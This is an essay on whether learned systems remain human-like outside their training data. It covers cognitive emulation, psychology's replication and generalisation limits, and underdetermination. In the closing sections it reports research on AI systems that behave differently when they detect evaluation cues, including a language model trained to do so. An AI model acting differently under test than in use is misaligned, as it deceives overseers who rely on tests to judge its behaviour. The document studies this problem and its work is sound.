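# Verifying that learned systems remain human-like outside their training distribution

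## What the problem is and where it comes from

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Many learned systems reproduce something that people do, such as naming the objects in photographs, picking chess moves, answering questionnaires or continuing a piece of writing. Developers check these systems by comparing their outputs with people's on a finite collection of cases, and a good system agrees with people on nearly all of them. But the system must then handle cases outside that collection. Verifying that it remains human-like there means finding reasons, before the new cases arise, to believe that the agreement will continue.

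A learned system that agrees with people on its training distribution sometimes stops agreeing with them outside it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. It found and correctly named cows in alpine pastures but missed cows on beaches or labelled them poorly, a mistake that a child who knows the word would not make. Their main experiment used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, which people had labelled by species. Classifiers trained on pictures from one set of camera sites mostly agreed with the human labels on further pictures from those sites, but made many more errors on the same species at new sites.

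The system probably learned to recognize cows partly by the grass around them. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so this rule does about as well on them as a rule that relies on the animal, but the two rules give different answers for a cow on a beach.

### Learning from examples

An image classifier of this kind is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write f for the formula and θ for the parameters, so that f_θ(x) is the output for photograph x. The training examples are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each y is the label that a person gave. A loss function L puts a number on how far an output lies from the label, and training adjusts θ in small steps to bring down the average

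(1/n) · [L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)].

Training keeps whatever settings lower the average error, without ever giving the system a definition of a cow. A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, learns the same way, with x as the text so far and y as the word the writer put next.

A learned system's training examples come from particular cameras, websites and years. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples are drawn from, together with how often each situation occurs. Developers usually hold back some examples for testing, and the system's score on them estimates how well it will do on new cases from the same distribution, but not from any other. An input is out of distribution if it is absent from the training distribution or far rarer there than in use.

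The problem is mildest when the inputs a system fails on are merely rare. Suppose that one photograph in a thousand shows a cow on a beach. A test of a thousand photographs then has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such picture (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and a system that fails on every one of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on average. Its developers may never notice the failure, though a coastal farmer who uses the system on pictures of cows on the beach would see it on the first day.

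Other inputs are of a kind that never appears in the training data, such as a drawing when every training example was a photograph, a species that no camera had recorded, or an event later than the newest text. A larger test set from the same source does not help test for these, because it contains no such inputs either.

A system can also create new situations through its own actions. For example, an imitation learner, a system trained to predict or reproduce what people do, might be trained on recordings of careful drivers. These drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show a car with two wheels on the verge. The system steers slightly worse than the drivers did and drifts onto the verge, where it has few examples of what a driver does next, so it steers even worse. The training distribution came from the drivers' behaviour, so the system's own behaviour can take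 it outside that distribution even if nothing outside the car changes. A language model writing a long text has the same problem, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

### Four levels of likeness

The term "human-like" is vague unless researchers specify in what respect, and they often don't. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, Adrian de Wynter, of Microsoft and the University of York, found that 57 per cent of 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 started from the premise that language models have human-like traits. The figure is rough because he used a language model to help filter the papers, but the assumption seems common enough to make a stricter vocabulary worthwhile.

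A learned system can resemble people at four levels. It can make the same choices, such as giving the same label, move or answer. It can show the same pattern of errors, going wrong in the same places and in the same direction. It can have the same internal representations, so that it treats situations as similar when people do. Or it can share the mechanism, using the same internal steps to turn an input into an output.

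An older scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982), helps to place these. It distinguishes three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure.

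The two schemes correspond loosely. Agreement in choices is evidence that a system and a person compute the same thing, which is what Marr's computational level describes. Representations and mechanism both belong to his algorithmic level. Errors fall between the two levels. They are observable behaviour, but they also carry information about the procedure, because different procedures for the same task tend to fail in different cases.

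None of the four levels of likeness includes the hardware, and de Wynter's paper contains an example that shows why. According to The Decoder, he built a tiny neural network in the map editor of the strategy game Age of Empires II, using goats as bits. A goat on grass is a 0 and a goat on a bridge is a 1. The network learned the logical function AND, and it would give the same outputs on an ordinary chip.

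Addition, which Marr also used as an illustration, shows that a match at one level is weak evidence of a match at the next. A child who adds column by column from the right and never carries will answer 75 for 47 + 38. On a sheet of a hundred two-digit sums, ten of which need a carry from the units, the child and a calculator will give the same answer 90 times, but they will share no errors because the calculator makes none. On a sheet where every sum needs such a carry, their agreement falls to zero.

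A table could replace the calculator, listing the child's answer for each of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. It would perfectly match the child's choices and errors on those pairs. But each entry is only a pair of numbers and an answer, so nothing in the table corresponds to tens and units. Given 147 + 238, the child writes 375, but the table has no entry for that pair.

Finally, suppose a device stores separate digits and drops the carry, as the child does, but works from the left. It gives the same answers as the child on sums of any length. But if we stop both after one column of 147 + 238, the child has a 5 in the units place, which is close to useless as an estimate of the sum, while the device has a 3 in the hundreds place, which is roughly right.

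In all these comparisons, the difference existed from the start but appeared only when conditions changed. If two systems matched fully in mechanism, taking the same steps from the same starting state, they would give the same output for any input, familiar or not. Mechanism is therefore the most attractive level to match, but it is also the hardest to check, because behavioural tests measure only the outputs for chosen inputs and do not reveal the steps directly.

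### Why anyone wants the property

People are not especially safe, but other people know a good deal about how they behave. A hospital can take on a new doctor without examining her on every illness because it relies on what trained people generally do when they are out of their depth, which is to hesitate, ask a colleague or refer the patient on. Laws, contracts, audits and supervision similarly assume that workers get tired, can do only so much in a day, and make mistakes of a kind that supervisors have seen before. Much of this knowledge would carry over to a machine that was human-like at the right level, even in situations where nobody had tested it, but the same knowledge would mislead us about a machine that was human-like only on the test cases.

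The AI safety firm Conjecture based a research programme on this reasoning. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the firm in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*, and it published its main safety proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, in February 2023. *Cognitive Emulation* calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", which is a demand about mechanism in the sense used above.

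### What cognitive emulation requires

One of the proposal's five parts is that the emulation should be logical rather than physical. Engineers reproduce a process of thought, which can run on neural networks or ordinary code as long as the abstraction does not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, where programmers must use a special keyword to mark any code not covered by the usual guarantees about memory.

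The proposal uses the term "Magic" for computation that works well although nobody knows why. This includes most of modern machine learning and, according to the proposal, a lot of human intuition. Developers are to use as little Magic as they can and record where they use it.

Conjecture also wants designers to predict the system's capabilities and keep them within the human range. It says present methods do not allow this, noting that people kept finding new capabilities in the language model GPT-3 long after its release. The fourth part is to exploit the human range once the system is inside it. Conjecture's test is that if emulations replace the human participants in any scheme for building AI, the scheme should neither break nor behave very differently. The last part is that the systems should be roughly as corrigible as people, meaning as willing to take on new tasks and accept correction.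 Conjecture expected that designers could largely leave out emotions, values and desires.

The proposal depends on the claim that such a system, "when in doubt, will default to human-like failure modes". This is a claim about behaviour out of distribution, and the litmus test does not establish it. Swapping people for emulations compares only what they do, and the table of the child's answers would pass a swap on any worksheet of two-digit sums. The proposal therefore relies on understanding the system from the inside. It contrasts this approach with whole-brain emulation, where the assurance comes from trusting the copying process while the copy remains a black box.

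Conjecture said in a footnote that human thinking is probably not unusually robust in very strange conditions, and that the benefit comes from familiarity with the conditions in which it works tolerably well. So even a perfect emulation would give little assurance in situations where nobody knows how people behave. The firm also accepted that its path to advanced AI would be slower.

### Objections, and what became of the programme

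Conjecture also posted the text on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research. A reader there responded to the sentence about systems that are as safe as humans for the same reasons, objecting that this seems to require understanding why humans have those safety properties, which seems difficult. The objection is strong, because a copy of human thought made without that understanding would be entirely Magic. A designer who instead builds the process from understood parts has to decide which parts to include, and the plan to leave out emotions and values shows the danger. If people refrain from harming others partly through fear or sympathy, a system with their reasoning but not their feelings may lack what made the reasoning safe, and might still solve every test problem as a person would.

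A reader on the same site also denied that anyone has much experience building safe systems out of people, citing corporations racing to build AI as the counterexample. Others pointed out that emulations could run much faster than people and in many copies. Even if emulations worked exactly as human brains do, what is known about individuals may not apply to thousands of identical people thinking at a hundred times normal speed, because nobody has experience with that situation.

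By July 2023 the plan had become more practical. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes language models trained for specific, predictable tasks, used sparingly, and joined by explicit steps that a user can read and edit. The design avoids uncapped scaling, autonomous agents, large black boxes and policies produced entirely by optimisation. Conjecture argued that, done well, it would turn the risk of misaligned AI into the more familiar risk of misuse. Written-out steps make a system easier to follow, but each language model in the chain is still a learned system with its own training distribution. The question of whether behaviour stays human-like outside that distribution therefore applies to every model, and also to the chain as a whole when one model passes another an unusual input.

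Conjecture also worked on a product called *Tactics*, which it presented as the foundation of cognitive emulation. *Tactics* offered a way of programming with AI in which users could review every step. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, later wrote instead of "cognitive software", meaning roughly the instructions one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They retold a story about a database at the software company Oracle, whose code is so tangled that programmers have to run millions of tests after changing one line. Neural networks are worse, they argued, because nobody can test the parts separately, and a change that fixes the result on one evaluation often spoils another. They also argued that the better people understand a system, the easier it is to predict outside its normal range. The emphasis had moved from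 human-likeness to intelligibility, which is a different property, since a system such as a spreadsheet can be intelligible without being human-like.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, as its US director. The company's end is weak evidence about the idea, since firms close for many reasons, but there is little other evidence. Conjecture's 2023 proposal and introduction report no experiment comparing a finished system with people, and the proposal withheld technical details because, it said, others were racing to build powerful AI.

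The reader's objection to cognitive emulation applies to any system that is supposed to be safe because it resembles people. It raises three questions. The first is what behaviour is required in situations that nobody has listed. An answer would be a specification precise enough to check a system against, and it would have to draw on some account of what people themselves do in new situations. The second is what evidence could show that a system meets the specification in those situations, when every test uses cases that somebody thought to try. The third is how closely a system must resemble people to be safe, and at which of the four levels.

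## What the study of the mind can say about new situations

What people do can be specified as a function from situations to distributions over responses. For each situation s, the function gives P(r | s), the share of people who would respond with r. Suppose a customer asks a shop assistant for a refund one day after the deadline. The function might give 60 per cent refusing, 30 per cent asking the manager and 10 per cent giving the refund. A tester could put the same request to the system many times and compare the shares of its responses with these.

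Matching the share of people who make each choice, one situation at a time, is not quite enough. Suppose that half of all shop assistants always refuse late refunds and the other half always grant them. A system that tosses a coin for each customer matches these shares on every request. But it treats ten customers in a row alike only about once in 500 runs, whereas every real assistant always does. So the description of a situation has to include what the same person did earlier. The function also needs a named population, because shop assistants in different places may behave differently, and it covers only choices and errors, not representations or mechanism.

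The obvious place to look for this function is cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists and others. Cognitive scientists have worked out parts of it, some very accurately, but each part covers a small set of situations.

### One theory for each task

In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1973) complained that the results of experimental psychology did not form a coherent whole, however good each one was. He admired the symposium papers he had to comment on, but he tried to put them all together and could not. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions that they hoped to settle by experiment, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers in 18 years on one small puzzle, about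 how people report sounds played to both ears at once, and he was confident that the latest would not settle it either.

Newell's diagnosis matters more to the specification problem than his complaint does. He called behaviour "programmable", meaning that people shape what they do to suit their goals. He argued that one cannot predict what people will do without knowing which method they will use. Working out the method requires knowing their goals, the structure of the task, and the fixed features of their mental machinery, and these are usually enough.

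People can do the same mental arithmetic in different ways. To add 98 and 47, one person adds column by column, while another moves 2 from the 47 to make 100 and then adds the remaining 45. Experiments on forgetting to carry describe the first person's errors but not the second's. In an unfamiliar task, nobody yet knows which method people will pick.

Newell suggested, among other remedies, building a single program that performs many tasks. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he worked on such a program, called SOAR, until his death in 1992, and presented it as a unified theory of cognition. Others replied that psychologists could win the game of twenty questions, and some have since tried for breadth by other means, as with Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in 160 experiments. Breadth helps because a program that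 handles a hundred tasks with the same machinery at least makes a prediction about a new one, which a hundred separate theories do not. But somebody still has to describe the new task to the program and supply the person's goals, and in a strange enough situation both the description and the goals are in doubt.

### Findings that hold for some materials and some people

The known parts of the function come from experiments, many of which give a different result when repeated. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36 per cent of the repetitions found one, and the effects in the repetitions were on average about half as large.

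Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the repetitions were not faithful. In one case the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the researchers who repeated the study asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. If the critics were right, some of the original findings were true but narrow. Such findings would still be of little use in a specification, because a result that disappears when the experimenter changes the story or the country cannot be carried over to a situation that differs in more ways.

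*Many Labs 2* (2018) tested part of this dispute by trying to replicate 28 findings with more than 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and most of the effects varied little between samples, so differences in population were probably not the main reason for the failures. But everyone received nearly the same materials, so the project didn't test what happens when the materials change.

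Tal Yarkoni, in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), argued that this gap exists in most of psychology. One of his examples is the claim that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognizing it later. About thirty laboratories had jointly repeated the experiment with a great many participants, but all of them showed the same short video of a bank robbery. The combined result is precise for that video but is a sample of one as evidence about faces and descriptions in general. When Yarkoni added a plausible amount of variation between videos to the analysis, the range of possible effects widened to include zero. His argument applies directly to P(r | s), since an experimenter who has tested one s has very little basis for estimating P(r | s) at neighbouring values of s.

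A specification of human-like behaviour also depends on which people it is based on. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) that 96 per cent of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's people. This matters a great deal for some tasks, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. When Henrich and other researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. A specification that pooled the fifteen societies would describe a distribution found in none of them, and one based on students would classify behaviour in most of these societies as not human-like.

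### How much a theory leaves out

People within one population also differ, and the same person may answer differently on another day. This variation limits how well any model can predict their answers, and the limit is called the noise ceiling. If 70 per cent of people choose A and the rest choose B, a model that predicts the same answer for everybody is right for at most 70 per cent of them. Researchers often estimate the noise ceiling by splitting the participants at random into two halves and measuring how well one half's answers predict the other's.

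The ceiling depends on what the model has to predict. Averages over many people are much steadier than individual answers, so a model of averages has a higher ceiling. When people disagree strongly and the sample is small, the ceiling is low, and a model that reaches it may still be wrong in ways the data are too noisy to reveal.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this into a score for theories:

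completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule, and the best achievable error comes from a predictor that makes perfect use of the available information. A theory scores 0 if it does no better than the crude rule and 1 if it captures everything predictable.

Their main example concerns lotteries. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich had stated, for each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes, the smallest sure payment they would prefer to it. The naive rule predicts that this payment equals the lottery's average winnings, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Expected utility theory, in which people value money along a curve and weigh each value by its probability, brought the error down only to 99.67. Cumulative prospect theory also lets people distort probabilities and treat losses differently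 from gains, and its error was 67.38. To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each lottery, and the table's error was 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23 ≈ 0.95.

The same calculation gives 0.11 for expected utility. Prospect theory removes only about a third of the naive rule's raw error, but nearly all of the remaining error comes from disagreement between students, which no rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities could predict.

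Other tasks gave lower scores. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of coin flips, the better of two models of how people misjudge randomness was 24 per cent complete. For choices in unfamiliar two-player games, they tested a model in which players think only a few steps ahead about their opponent. It scored 68 and 67 per cent on two sets of games and 97 per cent on a third, although in every game it predicted the action that pays best against an opponent who moves at random. In the third set, that action was far better than the alternatives, and most people chose it. Completeness therefore depends on the situations tested as well as the theory. The researchers warned that their own headline result might not hold for lotteries with more than two outcomes. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews later work and finds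 that economic models are nearly complete for some problems and fall far short of machine-learning algorithms for others.

A model can also score highly because it is flexible. The lookup table scores 1 by construction but has no entry for a fifty-first lottery, just as the table of the child's sums had none for 147 + 238. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly a model fits invented data. If a model could have fitted almost any answers, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about new cases.

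*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) raises a related worry about the usual score, which uses only the model's best-fitting parameter values. It proposes an alternative, probabilistic completeness, which takes into account all the values the theory allows and so gives lower scores to theories that permit many poor fits. This is closer to the situation of someone who needs a prediction before there is any data to fit.

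None of these refinements extends the measure to a situation without data. Estimating the best achievable error requires many people's answers to the same question. If nobody has faced the situation, the measure's denominator is unknown, and one cannot tell whether a theory captures 11 per cent or 95 per cent of what people would do.

### What ten thousand gambles showed

Fifty lotteries provide little evidence for a theory of choice. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles, A and B, on 9,831 problems, over thirty times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They defined a theory as a function from a pair of gambles to the probability that a person chooses A. This is the specification used in this section, restricted to choices between two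 gambles.

They searched whole families of theories instead of testing only the formulas theorists had written down. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of u(xᵢ)·pᵢ over its outcomes, where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability and u is the curve that turns money into value. The researchers kept this form and used a neural network to find the best u. Then they relaxed the assumptions step by step, first allowing people to distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, and finally allowing the appeal of one gamble to depend on what the other offered.

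The results partly support the classic theories. The network found a value curve much like those theorists had proposed, in which each extra unit of money matters less. This curve predicted the majority's choice in 81.4 per cent of problems, and adding distorted probabilities raised this to 82.3 per cent. The largest gain in prediction came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately, which raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent. Prospect theory makes that assumption, yet it did at least as well as each of 21 other well-known theories, including several that allow for context in some form.

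Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, did better than the original when the researchers used as few problems as earlier studies had, but worse when they used more. People also exaggerated small probabilities much less than in typical applications of prospect theory. The researchers thought this was partly because the new problems covered a wider range than the classic ones. Economists and psychologists had thus been choosing between theories, and estimating the size of effects, using a set of situations narrow enough to mislead them. A commentary quoted in NOMIS Foundation's *NOMIS is all about enabling outstanding talent to take on high-risk research* describes decades of stagnation in the field, with dozens of competing theories and little consensus, roughly as Newell had feared.

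Peterson and colleagues then built a model that blends two value curves and two ways of weighing probabilities, with the blend depending on the problem. It reached 84.2 per cent, and people can interpret its parts. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did something similar with over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. A neural network again predicted people's decisions better than the leading theories.

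Peterson and colleagues' results don't establish that the specification should be a large network trained on a great many human choices, because the roughly thousand problems they held back for testing came from the same collection as the rest. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested how well models fitted to one group of people predicted the choices of another, who often faced different lotteries too. Within one group, machine-learning methods slightly outperformed the economic theories. To measure transfer, the researchers divided a model's error on the new group by the lowest error that any of their methods reached when fitted to that group directly, so 1 is about as good as possible. For cumulative prospect theory, the ratio mostly lay between 1.02 and 2.62. For a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision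 trees, it ran from 1.02 to 6.42.

The gap almost vanished when Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries. So the forest predicted the choices of new people about as well as the theory did, but did worse on new lotteries. This is fairly good evidence that a theory's built-in assumptions help it to extrapolate, at least in this application. The test was still mild, because the new lotteries were described by the same variables, two prizes and a probability, whereas a new situation can contain something for which the theory has no variable.

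### Building a model on demand

People take new details into account all the time. If they hear that a rower slept badly, they adjust their guess about who will win, although nobody taught them a theory of how sleep affects rowing. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed that people build a small mental model for each situation from whatever background knowledge seems relevant, then reason consistently within it.

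In their computer version, a language model first translates the description of a situation into expressions in a programming language. It then lists the background factors that seem relevant and how they depend on one another, and writes a short program that assigns random values to whatever is unknown. The computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the reported facts, and calculates its answers from the rest. In one case, the description mentioned that a tug-of-war player called Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match. The program gave every player a 5 per cent chance of such an injury in any match and cut an injured player's strength to 70 per cent.

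The researchers tested this on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. A typical story said who beat whom in a few matches, then asked how strong certain players were, how hard they had tried, and who would win a new match. Participants gave five answers to each question so that they could show uncertainty. In the first experiment, with 78 people, the stories explained how strength and effort combined. In the second, with 80 people, the stories omitted this explanation. For the third, other participants wrote new facts into the stories, such as an injury or an energy drink, and 20 people judged the results.

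The program's answers generally matched people's, in both average and spread, about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other. The same language model matched people less closely when it answered the questions itself, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first. The difference was largest in the third experiment, where the facts were newest, and roughly absent for biathlon. The language model seemed to give too much weight to surprises. A single loss by a strong competitor could reverse its answer, whereas people weighed the loss against the rest of the record.

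This is the closest thing in the literature to a specification that extends itself to new situations, but it has serious limits, most of which Wong and colleagues report. The human data were noisy, so the ceiling the program reached was loose. Its answers were smoother than people's and often varied too little. It had trouble inventing new concepts, and it could not model an injury that affected only later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events. They did not compare it with the strongest reasoning models of the time.

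The choice of stories also made the test easier. Participants wrote 81 new facts, and the researchers kept nine, each about a single athlete. They also dropped a fourth sport, synchronized diving, because participants seemed confused and hardly agreed. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a specification for unfamiliar situations would have to cover such cases. When people are confused, there may be little agreement for a system to match.

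Using a model of this kind to check an AI system raises a further difficulty. The figure of 70 per cent for Kay's strength came from a language model, not from measurements of people. If the system under test is a similar language model, both may make the same wrong guess, and the system would then pass the check.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies the pattern of people's errors. A language model proposed programs to explain each of people's wrong answers to 723 puzzles, and 8,246 distinct programs remained after filtering. Work like this could greatly expand the record of how people go wrong. But each program is written to explain an error that somebody has already made, and predicting the error on a new puzzle is harder.

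### Situations that no person has been in

An injured rower is new to a participant in an experiment, but people have known injured athletes before. A software system can enter situations that people have no experience with. For example, its operators can copy it, run it at a hundred times human speed, or erase its memory of one afternoon.

Existing theories fail in these situations because their terms no longer have a settled meaning. In the formula for expected utility, x is what the person receives, but it is unclear whether x includes a prize that goes to a copy of the system. Similarly, a theory of attention might relate mistakes to hours spent on a task. For a system working at a hundred times human speed, one hour on the clock is a hundred hours of work at human speed, so the theory gives two very different predictions depending on which measure is used. Experiments on people could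 not have shown which measure is right, because for people the two are always equal.

When the study of the mind doesn't cover a situation, one could find the nearest human analogue, extrapolate a theory anyway, or ask people what behaviour they would find acceptable. These methods can give incompatible answers. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant talks with patients in the evening, and the hospital erases the day's conversations at midnight to protect patients' privacy. At eleven o'clock, a patient frightened about a scan asks the assistant to check on her in the morning. The assistant has information about the erasure. What would a person do in its place?

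The closest human case is perhaps a nurse at the end of a shift, who would say yes and leave a note for the morning staff. If the assistant does the same, it keeps the promise but defeats the purpose of the erasure.

A theory of repeated games gives a less attractive answer. In laboratory games, people cooperate partly because others can reward or punish them later, and they usually cooperate less when they know a round is the last. If midnight counts as the last round, the theory predicts that a person would say yes to calm the patient and then do nothing about it.

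If asked what is acceptable, patients and staff might well give a third answer, that the assistant should tell the patient it will not remember her request and suggest that she speak to the day nurse. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have run the survey, but few people seem likely to approve of the empty promise. An assistant that followed any one of the three answers would fail a test based on either of the others.

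Each method is also less definite than this makes it sound. If the analogue were instead a person with amnesia who relies on a notebook, the assistant would write to itself rather than to the staff. A different theory, in which people keep promises because breaking them makes them feel guilty, might restore the nurse's note, since the person making the promise at eleven o'clock can still feel guilty at the thought of breaking it. Choosing between analogues or theories requires knowing which features of the situation matter to people, and the specification was supposed to provide that knowledge.

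Judgements of acceptability are the easiest of the three to obtain, because researchers can ask about any situation they can describe and measure how far people agree. I expect most developers to rely on them. But these judgements describe how people want a system to behave, which is often better than they would behave themselves. The case for cognitive emulation was that supervisors already know how people go wrong. A system built to meet a standard of acceptable conduct may be safer or less safe than a person, but it might not fail in the ways people do, and then supervisors' knowledge of human failures would not help them anticipate its failures.

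## Why passing tests leaves untested behaviour open

Suppose the hospital's developers settle on one standard for their assistant, write down the required behaviour for a thousand situations, and find that the assistant meets it in every one. They would naturally expect it to behave well in the next situation too. A well-known philosophical argument denies that the test results alone support this expectation:

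1. Any test covers a finite number of cases.
2. For any finite set of cases, many rules give the same answers on all of them and different answers elsewhere.
3. Test results depend only on the answers in the tested cases, so they cannot favour one of these rules over another.
4. Therefore passing the test does not establish what the system will do in an untested case.

Passing tests leaves untested behaviour open, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 40 situations, and a tester checks 30 of them and finds that it agrees with people in all 30. Those results fit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, and in each of the ten untested situations half of the rules give yes and half give no. If every rule were equally likely at the outset, the chance of a human-like answer in the next situation would be one half, just as it was before any testing. Testing nine more situations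 would leave two rules that give opposite answers in the last one, so the chance there would still be one half.

The argument is valid and its premises are hard to dispute, but it only concerns what test results establish by themselves. Testers usually know more about the system, such as how it learned.

### Grue, quus and a machine with stored conversations

Nelson Goodman's version, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), uses an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who generalizes from "green" expects emeralds first examined after t to be green, while someone who generalizes from "grue" expects them to be blue.

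Goodman argued that whether grue seems artificial, with a date built into it, depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" describe things that are blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. A person who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think that green was the word with the date in it. Anyone who wants to choose the most natural rule therefore faces a further difficulty, because what counts as natural depends on vocabulary.

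Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that are well entrenched, meaning that people have often used them in predictions that came true. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, notes that it has received surprisingly little attention. Entrenchment doesn't help much with a learned system, because a classifier forms its own categories during training. "Cow" is well entrenched in English, but the classifier's category may be closer to "cow on grass".

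In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57. He defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both plus and quus, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. An imaginary sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along. The person might recall an instruction, such as to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

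Kripke goes further than Goodman, who asked what an observer may predict. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule the person was following. This doubt applies only partly to software, since a tester can run the program on 68 and 57. But if the output is 5, the tester has to decide whether the program added incorrectly or correctly followed some other rule, and the two diagnoses lead to different predictions for 69 and 58.

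In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses a thought experiment to raise a problem about mechanism. Programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation that could be typed in one hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that begins with everything typed so far and does the same. The list is finite but extremely long. With only 100 sensible options at each of 20 remarks, there would be 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ conversations. Block wanted to show that a system could converse sensibly about anything for an hour without being intelligent, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

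Block's machine would pass every possible one-hour test, so its failure does not come from one-hour cases that the tester left out. Like the table of the child's sums, it matches people's choices without sharing their mechanism. It fails in the second hour of a conversation because it has no stored replies for that hour.

### Equivalence under a test regime

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a preprint, gives the argument a statistical form. A test regime allows a finite set of exchanges between a tester and a system. A hypothesis about the system specifies its policy, which is the probability of each response given the exchange so far and any cues the system can observe. Let P_A(D) be the probability that the test produces the record D if hypothesis A is true. Hypotheses A and B are equivalent under the regime if

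P_A(D) = P_B(D) for every record D that the test could produce.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes behaviour only in the test's finite set of exchanges, that the possible systems include some whose responses depend on cues correlated with being tested, and that at least two hypotheses, A and B, agree throughout the test but differ outside it. The probability of an exchange is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses, averaged over the cues. Since A and B assign the same probabilities to every response in the test, they also assign the same probability to every record, and no way of scoring the records can tell them apart. A system that complies has therefore shown only that its policy is one of those that comply under the test conditions.

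The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such hypotheses exist, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility. Still, the formal version makes it clearer that running the same test a million times doesn't help, because equivalent hypotheses predict the same results each time. It also clarifies that a system that responds to cues can depart from human behaviour even on a question that was in the test, if the cue is missing when a real user asks it.

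One of the preprint's examples is an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. Three different agents could pass this test. The first avoids lava everywhere. The second relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third changes its objective depending on the guardrails, taking the safe path where they are dense and a risky short cut where they are not. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently depending on signs of evaluation, which shows that such systems can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

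The preprint also bounds how far behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the information that the system's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used, and suppose that the two are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any response can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points, and if I is zero, there is no difference. The bound is a good reason to make tests resemble real use.

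The bound gives much less protection in new situations, because it applies to behaviour averaged over all cases. A rare situation hardly raises I, and a system could fail every time that situation occurs without breaking the bound. Common new situations do raise I, because their content distinguishes use from testing. Once I reaches 0.5, the bound allows any difference in behaviour.

### Does testing give only an illusion of safety?

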